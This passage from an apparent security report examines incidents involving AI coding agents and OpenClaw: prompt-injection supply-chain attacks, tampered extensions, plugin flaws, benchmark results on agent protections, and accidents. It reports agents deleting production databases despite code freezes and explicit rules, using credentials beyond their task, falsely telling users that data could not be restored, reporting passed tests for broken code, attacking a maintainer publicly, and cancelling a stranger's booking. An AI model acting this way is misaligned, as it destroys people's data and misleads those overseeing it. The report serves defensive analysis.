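Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, writes that the agent ran with broad privileges, while Cline says its GitHub permissions were limited. Both descriptions are fair. The agent could not change Cline's source code, but it shared storage with the nightly job that published releases and had access to the publishing credentials. Limiting the agent's own permissions did little good because the agent could still affect that job through the shared storage.

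Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness privately on 1 January. Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable system within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked npm's overview page, which listed no active tokens, and concluded that they had finished. The exposed token still worked, and somebody used it eight days later.

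Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" to publish the release. This leaves out a step, because Cline had removed the flawed system by then. The actor must have taken the token earlier or got it from someone who had. Cline says the flaw caused the exposure and credits Khan with spotting signs of compromise in its nightly jobs, but it does not say who took the token or when. A prompt injection was probably the first step, but Cline could still have prevented the release by revoking the right token on 9 February.

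Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent. Any future automation of this kind will be able to read issues but not run commands. Publishing no longer depends on a long-lived token, and each version carries a signed record of the source code it came from. When staff replace a credential, they now check that the old one has stopped working.

### Cursor: a tampered copy of Claude Code

The Cursor incident also began with a credential. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, traces it to a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy recordings of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. The recordings came from users whose settings allowed Cursor to train models on their sessions. A small number of the recordings contained credentials that Cursor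 had failed to remove.

Some of those credentials gave the attacker access to online tools that Cursor used. There the attacker found archived source code, customer support conversations and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team. Cloudflare's support tickets had also contained such credentials when attackers copied them through Drift.

On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to replace files in the marketplace's cache, which stores the copies of extensions that it serves to users. The replacements were for versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 of the Claude Code extension on Windows and macOS. Anthropic had not published them, and the registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace never held them. They were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users requested them. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*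 (Rojas, 2026) describes up to 5,000 developers as exposed.

Cursor's *Security notice* explains that the extension sent details of the computer to the attacker and tried to set up a backdoor, a hidden way to log in later. The backdoor failed on most machines, partly because of mistakes in the malicious code and partly because it needed administrator rights that the extension lacked. Least privilege therefore helped many of these users against an attack nobody had foreseen. The extension still left behind the attacker's login key and some background programs. Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough, released clean-up scripts, and advised users with affected machines to replace any credentials the extension could have reached.

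In its first notice, on the day of the attack, Cursor named only version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected. It later added 2.1.312. A developer who had 2.1.312 and read only the first notice could have concluded there was nothing to check, though Cursor began contacting affected users directly the day after the attack.

| | Cline | Cursor's marketplace |
|---|---|---|
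| Date | 17 February 2026 | 29 October 2026 |
| Tampered versions | Cline command-line tool 2.3.0 | Claude Code extension 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 |
| Time available | About 8 hours | About 11 hours |
| Reach | More than 4,000 downloads | At most 5,000 users |
| Effect | Installed OpenClaw | Sent machine details, attempted a backdoor |
| Detection | Security vendors noticed the unexpected installations | Cursor's monitoring detected the intruder |
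| Immediate remedy | Version 2.4.0, token revoked | Extension removed, marketplace closed and rebuilt, attacker's server taken offline |

In Cursor's account, the company detected the intruder before the tampering, but it gives no date for the detection. If that order is right, the attacker reached the marketplace while Cursor was revoking credentials, much as Cline's intruder used a token that Cline thought it had deleted. Cursor has since stopped using Fireworks, replaced all credentials in its internal systems and, where it could, limited which networks a credential works from. It last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked an attempt.

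A sandbox around the agent would have done little in either case. Cline's extra instruction ran when the developer installed the package, before the agent had started, and the fake extension ran inside the editor. Keeping the whole development environment in a virtual machine would have contained more of the harm. A company that waited 24 hours before installing any update would have missed both tampered releases, which were gone within half a day. But a delay works only if somebody else finds the problem in that time, and it also postpones urgent fixes.

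### A flaw in how four agents installed plugins

On 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The flaw affected plugins, the add-ons that give an agent new abilities. GitHub Copilot is a coding agent, separate from the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot.

A careful company reviews a plugin and then pins it, recording the exact version the reviewer approved. The four agents requested the pinned version but did not verify that they had received it, so someone who controlled the plugin's source could supply different code while the record still showed the approved version. If the plugin updated automatically, the employee using the agent did not have to click anything. The new code would run with that employee's access.

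Reviewing and pinning plugins, the standard defence against a supplier that turns malicious or loses control of its code, largely failed to protect users from this flaw. As AIR Security puts it, "doing the right thing does not protect you". The marketplaces could not fully fix the flaw either, because the missing check belonged in the agent.

The company calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept after the Cline incident. The "millions of agents" it cites were vulnerable, not attacked. An attacker also had to control the source of a plugin that people already used, though this is easier than it sounds. AIR Security had earlier reported the hijacking of 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, through the repositories that stored the skills' files. It sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and says that neither was affected.

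Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that, as of 21 September, GitHub Copilot had no fix and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it. A company that still uses an unfixed agent can reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by removing plugins it does not need and turning off automatic updates for the rest.

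### How far the built-in protections help

Coding agents come with settings meant to limit what a malicious file can make them do. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well these settings work and how much they interfere with the agent's job. They first checked 40 coding harnesses for ten security features. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed that the feature was present in 205 and absent in 83. They could not determine whether it was present in the other 112, mostly because suppliers of closed-source products publish too little information.

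In 109 of the 205 confirmed cases (53 per cent), the user had to switch the feature on. This figure overstates the problem because one of the ten features is automatic approval, which skips requests for permission and which a cautious supplier should leave off. Without it, the share falls to 47 per cent. Nearly all read-only modes were also off by default, which is reasonable because a coding agent that can't edit files is of little use.

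For the tests, the researchers built 23 programming tasks, such as repairing a job scheduler, and planted malicious material in the project files, tools and outside services the agent would consult. The material presented harmful actions as routine steps. The user's request was always legitimate, and the agent could complete it without doing harm.

The team ran six harnesses with one protection switched on or off and the other settings unchanged. Each combination ran ten times per task, for 2,500 trials in all. Automatic checks detected what had changed, such as whether a protected file was gone or a secret had reached the attacker's address. Separate checks measured how much of the legitimate work the agent had finished. When a harness asked for approval, a second language model answered in place of a person.

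| Protection | Harnesses compared | Attack checks that succeeded, without and with it | Task checks passed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of actions by a second model | 6 | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
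| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on which folders it can use | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Limits on outside tools | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Marking the project as untrusted | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each protection faced different tasks and attacks, so the rows do not rank them. For example, the list of forbidden commands looks almost perfect, but the attacks it faced used commands already on the list. The filter for injected instructions made the least difference, which fits David C's and NVIDIA's Red Team's doubts about filters, though only one harness allowed the comparison.

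Network isolation considerably reduces agents' performance because legitimate work needs the network too. Of the 162 task checks that agents no longer passed with isolation on, 161 required a connection. Work on local files was barely affected. A company could presumably recover much of the lost performance by allowing the few addresses that a project needs, as NVIDIA recommends. The forbidden-command list slightly improved the agents' results. In some tasks, the attack had spoiled a report by getting a secret key copied into it, so blocking the attack also kept the report intact.

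Averages also hide large differences between products. Limits on folders stopped every attack in Codex and in gptme, a smaller open-source agent, but made no difference in Claude Code and almost none in Qwen Code, so the 46.9 per cent in the table describes none of the four. Marking projects as untrusted reduced usefulness only in Gemini CLI, which refused to start in such a project. The other four agents completed all of their work with that setting on, while attack success fell from 75.8 to 50.4 per cent. A deployer cannot assume that settings with similar names work the same way in different products.

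These rates are far above those that Trajectory Labs measured for Claude Code running Claude models. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with automatic approval, every attack check against Claude Code succeeded. But they ran all six harnesses on another model, GLM-5.2, to keep the comparison fair, and they used different attacks. The two results suggest that the choice of model may matter as much as the settings, but we can't tell from them how much of the gap is due to the model. HarnessSecurity-Bench is better evidence of how changing a setting affects the results than of how often a company's own agent would fail.

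### What agents add to an old kind of attack

Attackers were planting malicious packages and editor extensions long before coding agents existed, and they still do so without steering any agent. Open VSX, the registry behind Cursor's marketplace, had an incident in 2025. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) then announced automatic scanning of new extensions. Eight months later, Pluto Security (2026) linked 58 extension versions published there within five days to one malicious campaign. The method was old, but many of the extensions exploited the popularity of agents by using names that referred to AI tools such as Claude, Gemini and Cline.

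Gaining the developer's permissions is not new in this kind of attack either, because any extension or package that a developer installs can usually do what the developer can. If the attacker had tampered with a spelling checker in Cursor's marketplace instead of Claude Code, the victims would have been in the same position. Snyk and Cline both say that the techniques in the Cline case were already known, but that their combination stood out.

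But the combination depended on an agent. People normally just read GitHub issues, but Cline's agent made them a way to run commands. Cline compares this to giving every GitHub user a command line on its build system. A programmer could fix a similar fault in a script, as with SQL injection, but could not fix it in a model, so Cline had to remove the agent's access to the command line.

Malicious skills and instruction files can be harder to detect than malicious packages. A scanner can compare a package with known malicious code, but a skill can contain instructions for the same harmful action in ordinary English. The agent may also install a package or load a skill mid-task, when no developer is watching. Trent (2026) concludes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that companies should treat a coding agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer. This would be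 sensible even without adversaries, because coding agents have also deleted production data by mistake.

Agents also contributed to the Cursor breach, although no model followed an attacker's instructions. The attacker's first useful credentials came from recordings of agent sessions. When an agent fixes a program, it reads the settings files around it and prints the results of its commands, and any key that appears in either is recorded. Cursor kept such recordings for training and shared them with a supplier. A company that stores its passwords securely may therefore still have copies of them in its agents' logs or the agent provider's logs.

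## Replit and PocketOS: coding agents delete production data

The two best-known cases of a coding agent deleting a company's live data did not involve an attacker. In July 2025 the agent of Replit, a platform for building apps, emptied a database at SaaStr, which the investor Jason Lemkin founded as a community for software businesses. In April 2026 an agent in the Cursor editor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. Both customers published accounts, and the platforms that held the data confirmed the deletions, but some details come from only one side.

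### Replit: one database for testing and live use

Lemkin was trying out vibe coding, in which a person describes an app in ordinary language and an agent writes it. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he spent nine days instructing the agent to build a front end, the part that users see, for a database of business contacts. SaaStr writes that the agent had direct access to live data because Replit then used one database per app for both testing and production. Lemkin's team had assumed the two were separate, and SaaStr partly concedes that this mistake was its own fault.

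Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that erased records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", Fortune (2025) reports, but Lemkin had been building the app for only nine days, and neither side gives a measured time for the deletion.

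The agent then incorrectly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune reports that he recovered it manually, while Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery. NDTV reports that Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing data and reports to hide bugs. Both that accusation and the count of eleven warnings come only from Lemkin.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that within days Replit was testing separate databases for development and production. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data, gave the agent access to their documentation, and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

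### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS.

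The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Jer Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request that deleted the production database and the backups attached to it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say this took only 30 minutes once they were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

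Railway confirmed the central facts a few days later (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). On the customer's machine, the agent had found a token that gave access to the whole account. Railway's website delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, but the older API the agent used deleted it at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

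Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, replied that customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging, but he admitted that the easiest way to create one gave it the broadest access. Those limits restrict where a token works. Of the options he lists, only OAuth, which is meant for outside applications, has finer permissions, so a token for managing domains in PocketOS's production environment could presumably still have deleted the database there.

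| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Only the customer reports | Eleven warnings, invented data and reports | The task, the purpose of the token, the nine seconds |
| The platform confirms | The agent deleted production data during development work | The agent used an account-wide token, and deletion was immediate |
| Accounts differ on | Who restored the data | Whether customers could have used a narrower token |

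### What the agents wrote afterwards

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked, rated the damage 95 out of 100.

These statements are weak evidence of why the agents acted. Each model was continuing a conversation that by then included the damage and the user's complaint about it. Futurism warned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis. Replit's agent was confidently wrong about the backups shortly after it deleted the data. A log of the commands an agent ran is much better evidence, although it shows only what happened, not why.

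The false answer about backups could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it and started over, he would have lost data he could have restored. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent.

Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, warns more generally that an agent can follow one wrong decision with further actions that make things worse. Abdelwahab says that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, whereas a person who notices one stops and asks for help. After a suspected deletion, it is therefore safer to cut off the agent's access and consult the platform's documentation or staff than to ask the agent to fix it.

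### An instruction and a credential

Both agents had instructions that should have prevented the damage. At PocketOS, the rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's intent covered this case but its wording did not. Lemkin's freeze covered everything, and the Replit agent still broke it. An instruction works only if its writer foresees the dangerous action and the model complies.

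A read-only credential requires neither, because the database rejects any deletion the agent attempts. NVIDIA calls this kind of safeguard an infrastructure control.

The difference between a rule against deletion and a read-only credential grows with use. Suppose a model breaks the rule once in every 10,000 occasions when deletion looks useful, and a company's agents meet 50 such occasions a day (both figures are invented). The company can expect a forbidden deletion about every 200 days. A better model makes the interval longer. A read-only credential prevents deletion by that route, however many occasions arise.

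Replit's current documentation describes such a limit. The agent cannot modify the production database that Replit manages, and for most apps it can view live data only through a read-only copy. With this limit in place, Lemkin's agent could not have erased the records even if it had ignored every warning.

Some risk remains. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and Replit applies such changes to production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks the user to approve them, so the protection again depends on a person reading the request. An agent that can read live data might also leak it, as Copilot could.

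PocketOS shows a different weakness, in that a deployer can give an agent a harmless credential and still lose the database if the agent can reach a more powerful one. NVIDIA's Red Team had the same concern about secrets that an agent can read. Restricting the staging credential would have achieved little while the domain token was in a file on the same machine. Egress control might not have helped either, since an agent working on software hosted at Railway may have good reason to contact Railway.

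Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol. The customer then chooses which projects the agent may use, and no long-lived token stays on the disk. This is an improvement, but he overstates it when he says it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool inside a permitted project, and an old token elsewhere on the disk keeps working until somebody revokes it.

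Crane wants platforms to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. He also suggests asking the user to type the volume's name, but this would be weaker if the agent could type it. People approve nearly all routine requests, as Anthropic found with Claude Code, but requests to delete a production database should be rare enough that the owner reads them.

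### Backups within the agent's reach

A backup protects against a mistake only if the same mistake cannot destroy it. Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, stated that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. He describes such a backup as "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". PocketOS nominally had several copies of its data, but one request using one token deleted all the recent ones that Crane could reach.

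If an administrator's credential can delete a database and its 30 nightly backups, so can an agent that holds it. Adding backups limits the damage only if deleting at least one of them requires a different credential, which the agent does not have and cannot find. Railway keeps such copies offsite in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab writes that the agent's request made the customer's backups look unavailable, but he does not specify which copies Railway used to recover the data. Whichever it used, PocketOS got its data back because Railway could reach data that the token could not permanently delete.

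Delayed deletion offers similar protection by giving people time to notice. How well this works depends on the length of the delay and whether it covers every way of deleting data. Railway already had a 48-hour delay when PocketOS lost its database, but it applied only to deletions made through the website. Railway has since extended the delay's coverage, but 48 hours is still short for a small company. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, possibly before anyone has noticed. Replit allows seven days for a removed production database.

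These delays apply when somebody deletes a whole volume or database. Lemkin's agent erased the records inside a database, and Replit's documentation describes a separate recovery method for that problem. A deployer therefore needs to test whether it can restore individual records as well as a whole database, without relying on the agent's description of the backups.

### Cyera's catalogue of damage without an attacker

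The data-security company Cyera has tried to catalogue accidents like these two deletions. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public reports, dated between September 2023 and May 2026, from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the collection, pick out relevant cases and group them, and then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an autonomous system directly harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

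| Type | Cases | An example, as Cyera describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | Claude Code wiped much of a user's Windows drive during a session left unattended for about 40 minutes |
| Weak access control, bypassed safeguards or extra privileges | 59 | Claude Code opened a new cloud project with billing that the user had not authorised |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 | An agent at Amazon deleted and recreated part of a live system, causing an outage of about 13 hours |
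| Silent errors | 23 | Agents reported passed tests for code that did not work |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 | Claude Code displayed keys from a developer's local files |
| Lost money | 19 | A trading agent lost 62 per cent of its capital in 17 days |

The types add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Cyera does not explain the difference. The counts therefore give only a rough idea of which accidents get reported. Deletion is the most common type, at about 30 per cent of the 218.

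Some entries also look doubtful. Cyera writes that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Crane and Railway had both announced the data's recovery a month earlier. It also lists three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. Because the sum is identical, some of these may be retellings of one story. Many other entries each rest on a single user's GitHub complaint, which may be accurate but gives only one side.

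The catalogue misses accidents that nobody noticed or made public, and it is skewed towards dramatic ones such as a deleted database, which stops a business at once and is newsworthy. Cyera itself expects that companies leave many exposed secrets and excessive permissions unreported. Its figures could therefore overstate the share of deletions and understate the total number of accidents.

Cyera also benefits from a high count. Two months after the catalogue appeared, it was promoting Agent Guardian, a product for controlling agents, with a series of articles on the same theme, including *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). This is a reason to check its numbers, but the evidence that such accidents happen does not depend on them, since Replit and Railway both confirmed accidents that embarrassed them.

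Cyera found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which it links to the spread of coding agents. More agents would cause more accidents even if each became somewhat safer, and the publicity around Replit probably made people more willing to report accidents. Reports continued in September 2026, when Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* described an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covers the loss of a finished season from a production server.

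Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* says security frameworks have been slow to include such cases because most assume an attacker. OWASP's 2026 list of agent risks does have a "Rogue Agents" category and records the Replit deletion.

### User error or a faulty product

Some observers mainly blame the customers. The Stack considered the Replit affair overblown and faulted Lemkin for accepting the agent's word that he could not restore his data. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the PocketOS outage partly to giving an agent access to production. One reply in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* says that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions.

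This argument has some merit. PocketOS kept a powerful token where an agent could read it, and its only backup outside the volume was three months old. A badly written script or a thief with the same token could have deleted the same data.

Crane blames the products. He had paid for a leading model, set explicit safety rules and used an editor whose maker advertised protection against destructive actions. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. If a contractor hired to fix a lock found a master key in a drawer and used it to clear out the storeroom, the owner would be at fault for leaving the key there, but few people would say the contractor had just done the job.

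The user-error explanation fits the Replit case worst. Lemkin had told the agent to stop, and SaaStr says that Replit's design gave him no way to enforce a freeze. He could not keep the agent out of production while the app had only one database. He could have questioned the agent's claim about backups, but that would have affected only the recovery. Masad did not blame him, and wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible".

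Responsibility is more evenly spread in the PocketOS case. The company could have stored the token elsewhere and kept a recent copy of its data with another provider. But only Railway could delay deletions on its older route or make the narrower tokens easier to find, and only Cursor could change how its agent handled a destructive request. Railway added the delay within days and promised to look again at how easy the narrower tokens are to find. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but reports no answer from either.

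Crane still uses AI every day and told Leib that he had thought he was protected. Abdelwahab writes that many of Railway's newer customers arrive through an agent and vary much more in experience than the engineers the company built the platform for. These customers are less likely to know what a token can do, so the platform's default settings may be the only limits in place.

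## OpenClaw: an always-on agent that employees installed themselves

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer or a rented server. It keeps working between requests, whereas the agents that deleted data at SaaStr and PocketOS were working on tasks a developer had requested. The owner picks a language model, connects OpenClaw to accounts such as email and a calendar, and sends it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Slack.

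Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. "Two months ago, I hacked together a weekend project," he wrote in a post quoted in Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. By the time of the post, the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub and had drawn two million visitors in a single week. Willison (2026) put the number of stars at 196,000 by 15 February. Stars only show how many people bookmarked the project, and nobody knows how many run it. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort writes of millions of users, which is possible but hard to check.

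Some of those people use it at work. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* notes that people tend to install it outside their company's usual software channels. In *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, a Forrester analyst describes wanting to try it and finding too few reasons to at home, but "dozens of use cases" at work. The tampered release of Cline installed OpenClaw for a few developers who had not asked for it.

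### How it differs from a coding agent

A coding agent usually starts when a developer gives it a task and stops when the task is done. But OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", which by default prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The owner can also schedule jobs, such as a news briefing at seven each morning.

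OpenClaw also keeps a long-term memory and daily logs as text files, next to files that describe its owner, its personality and its standing instructions. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* identifies this memory, which can reach back weeks or months, as the key to making the assistant work.

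A coding agent mostly needs a project folder and a command line. OpenClaw also has a command line, and Bitsight lists GitHub, Trello, Notion, Gmail, the social network X and smart-home devices among the services and devices it can connect to. TechSpot counts 29 messaging channels people can use to talk to it. OpenClaw gains new abilities through skills, which anyone can publish in a public library called ClawHub.

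OpenClaw's documentation, *Security* (2026), says the software is designed for one trusted operator per installation and does not protect people who share an agent from one another. That is reasonable for a personal assistant on a home computer. But when an employee connects OpenClaw to a work mailbox, the data belongs to the employer, who has not chosen the model, the skills or the settings.

### Installations open to the internet

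Owners manage OpenClaw through a control page in a web browser. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, reports that a security researcher found hundreds of these pages reachable from the internet in January. The researcher could read credentials for the connected applications and give the agents commands. Anyone else who found the pages could have taken full control of the agents.

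Later counts were much higher, but they differ. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026. In February the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Its count then passed 135,000, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) reports about 245,000, far more than any other count, but the site doesn't provide enough evidence for that figure.

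longform.social reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 installations on 31 March, and presents this as a fall of 53 per cent from SecurityScorecard's 135,000. But the two companies count differently. Compared with Censys's own January figure, exposure had nearly tripled. Even that comparison is rough, because the January search looked for page titles with the project's two earlier names and the March one used a different technique. Whether exposure rose or fell that spring is therefore unclear.

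Sources also disagree about the cause. HEAL Security blames a default setting that makes the control page available on every network the computer is connected to. Censys, which examined the installations itself, writes that by default only the owner's computer can open the page, and that the documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for access from elsewhere. If Censys is right, most of these owners had opened the page to the internet themselves, perhaps without understanding the consequences.

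None of these figures counts victims. Most of the installations that Censys found still required an access token, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. SecurityScorecard linked 549 (about 1.4 per cent) of the 40,214 installations it found to earlier breach activity, but this might only mean that the same internet address had been involved in a breach before anyone installed OpenClaw there. Infosecurity Magazine reports that SecurityScorecard found 63 per cent of installations to be vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's own *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4 per cent.

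Bruneau (2026), in *Scanning for AI Models*, reports that his monitoring sensor began recording probes looking for OpenClaw and other AI tools on 10 March. Reports from other sensors suggested that all the probes came from a single address, so they are not evidence of a wave of attacks.

### Malicious skills

The evidence of bad intent is much stronger for ClawHub. Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills in the library on 1 February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. That is about one in eight, compared with the one in 630 that Yang and colleagues cite for community registries in general.

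One campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills. Without it, the rate would have been 6 in 2,522, or about one in 420, which is not so far from the rate in other registries. A single attacker or group could fill about an eighth of the library because publishing a skill was easy and nobody checked it first. The audit's count does not show how many people installed these skills or what they lost.

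OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, examine every skill. According to OpenClaw's announcement, VirusTotal compares the skill's files with known files, and a language model then reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they would do. ClawHub approves a skill that looks harmless, puts a warning on a suspicious one and blocks a malicious one. It repeats the scan daily in case a skill changes.

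The announcement calls scanning "not a silver bullet" because it can miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language. TechInformed reports that a separate review by Snyk, which included human checking, confirmed malicious payloads in the instructions of some skills. In June 2026, months after scanning began, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported newly found malicious skills, including two that delivered programs for stealing information from Macs.

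The scanner also flags harmless skills. In one month in 2026, the project closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub. About 460 of these were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. An owner who sees many false warnings may well start to ignore them.

### Flaws in the program

OpenClaw's own code also had serious faults, including three that Techzine says the project fixed on 29 January 2026. One, rated 8.8 out of 10, let an attacker take control of the agent by getting its owner to click a link, even if the agent's control page was not reachable from the internet. The counts of exposed installations therefore left out many people who were at risk. Most of the installations visible to researchers were still running older versions when Techzine wrote.

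More flaws followed quickly. AISLE, Fort's company, used an AI system to find 15 in a couple of weeks. In April Cyera disclosed four, which have since been fixed. ClawSpiral gives the worst of these a score of 9.6. That flaw let an attacker write files outside the OpenShell sandbox, which shows that the software used to confine an agent can have faults of its own.

According to Steinberger's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw received 1,309 vulnerability reports between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. The project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, it rejected 95. Steinberger complains that many merely described intended behaviour, such as plugins being able to run code.

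His complaint is fair, since AI tools had made plausible but worthless reports easy to write. But the project decides which reports are valid under its rule of one trusted operator, and a company whose staff share an agent might count some of the rejected reports as real problems. And 535 confirmed flaws in under four months, 14 of them critical, is a lot for a program that has access to someone's email.

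### Damage that people have reported

Several of the clearest reports of actual harm involve no attacker. In February 2026 a user told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, according to a post that Willison quotes. Her instruction failed, as Lemkin's code freeze had, and the messaging app that made the agent convenient did not let her stop it.

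Other cases harmed people who had never installed OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used charting library, rejected a code change from an AI agent, which then published an article attacking him. Willison infers from the account's lobster-themed profile that the agent was probably running OpenClaw. In August, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found that a gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this by removing the first person on a waiting list, which moved its owner from fourth place to third.

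These anecdotes suggest that agents' autonomy is a risk as well as their access, though a deleted inbox can sometimes be restored. SecurityScorecard argues that the immediate risk is "not autonomy, but access", which fits the exposed control pages. The gym's system would also have let anyone cancel a stranger's place, but the person on the waiting list lost theirs because an agent went looking for a way to help its owner.

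### Agents of Chaos

In early 2026 Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with stored memory, a command line and access to email and the chat service Discord. The agents had no restrictions on which tools they could use, and some had administrator rights. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but most attacks came from other people.

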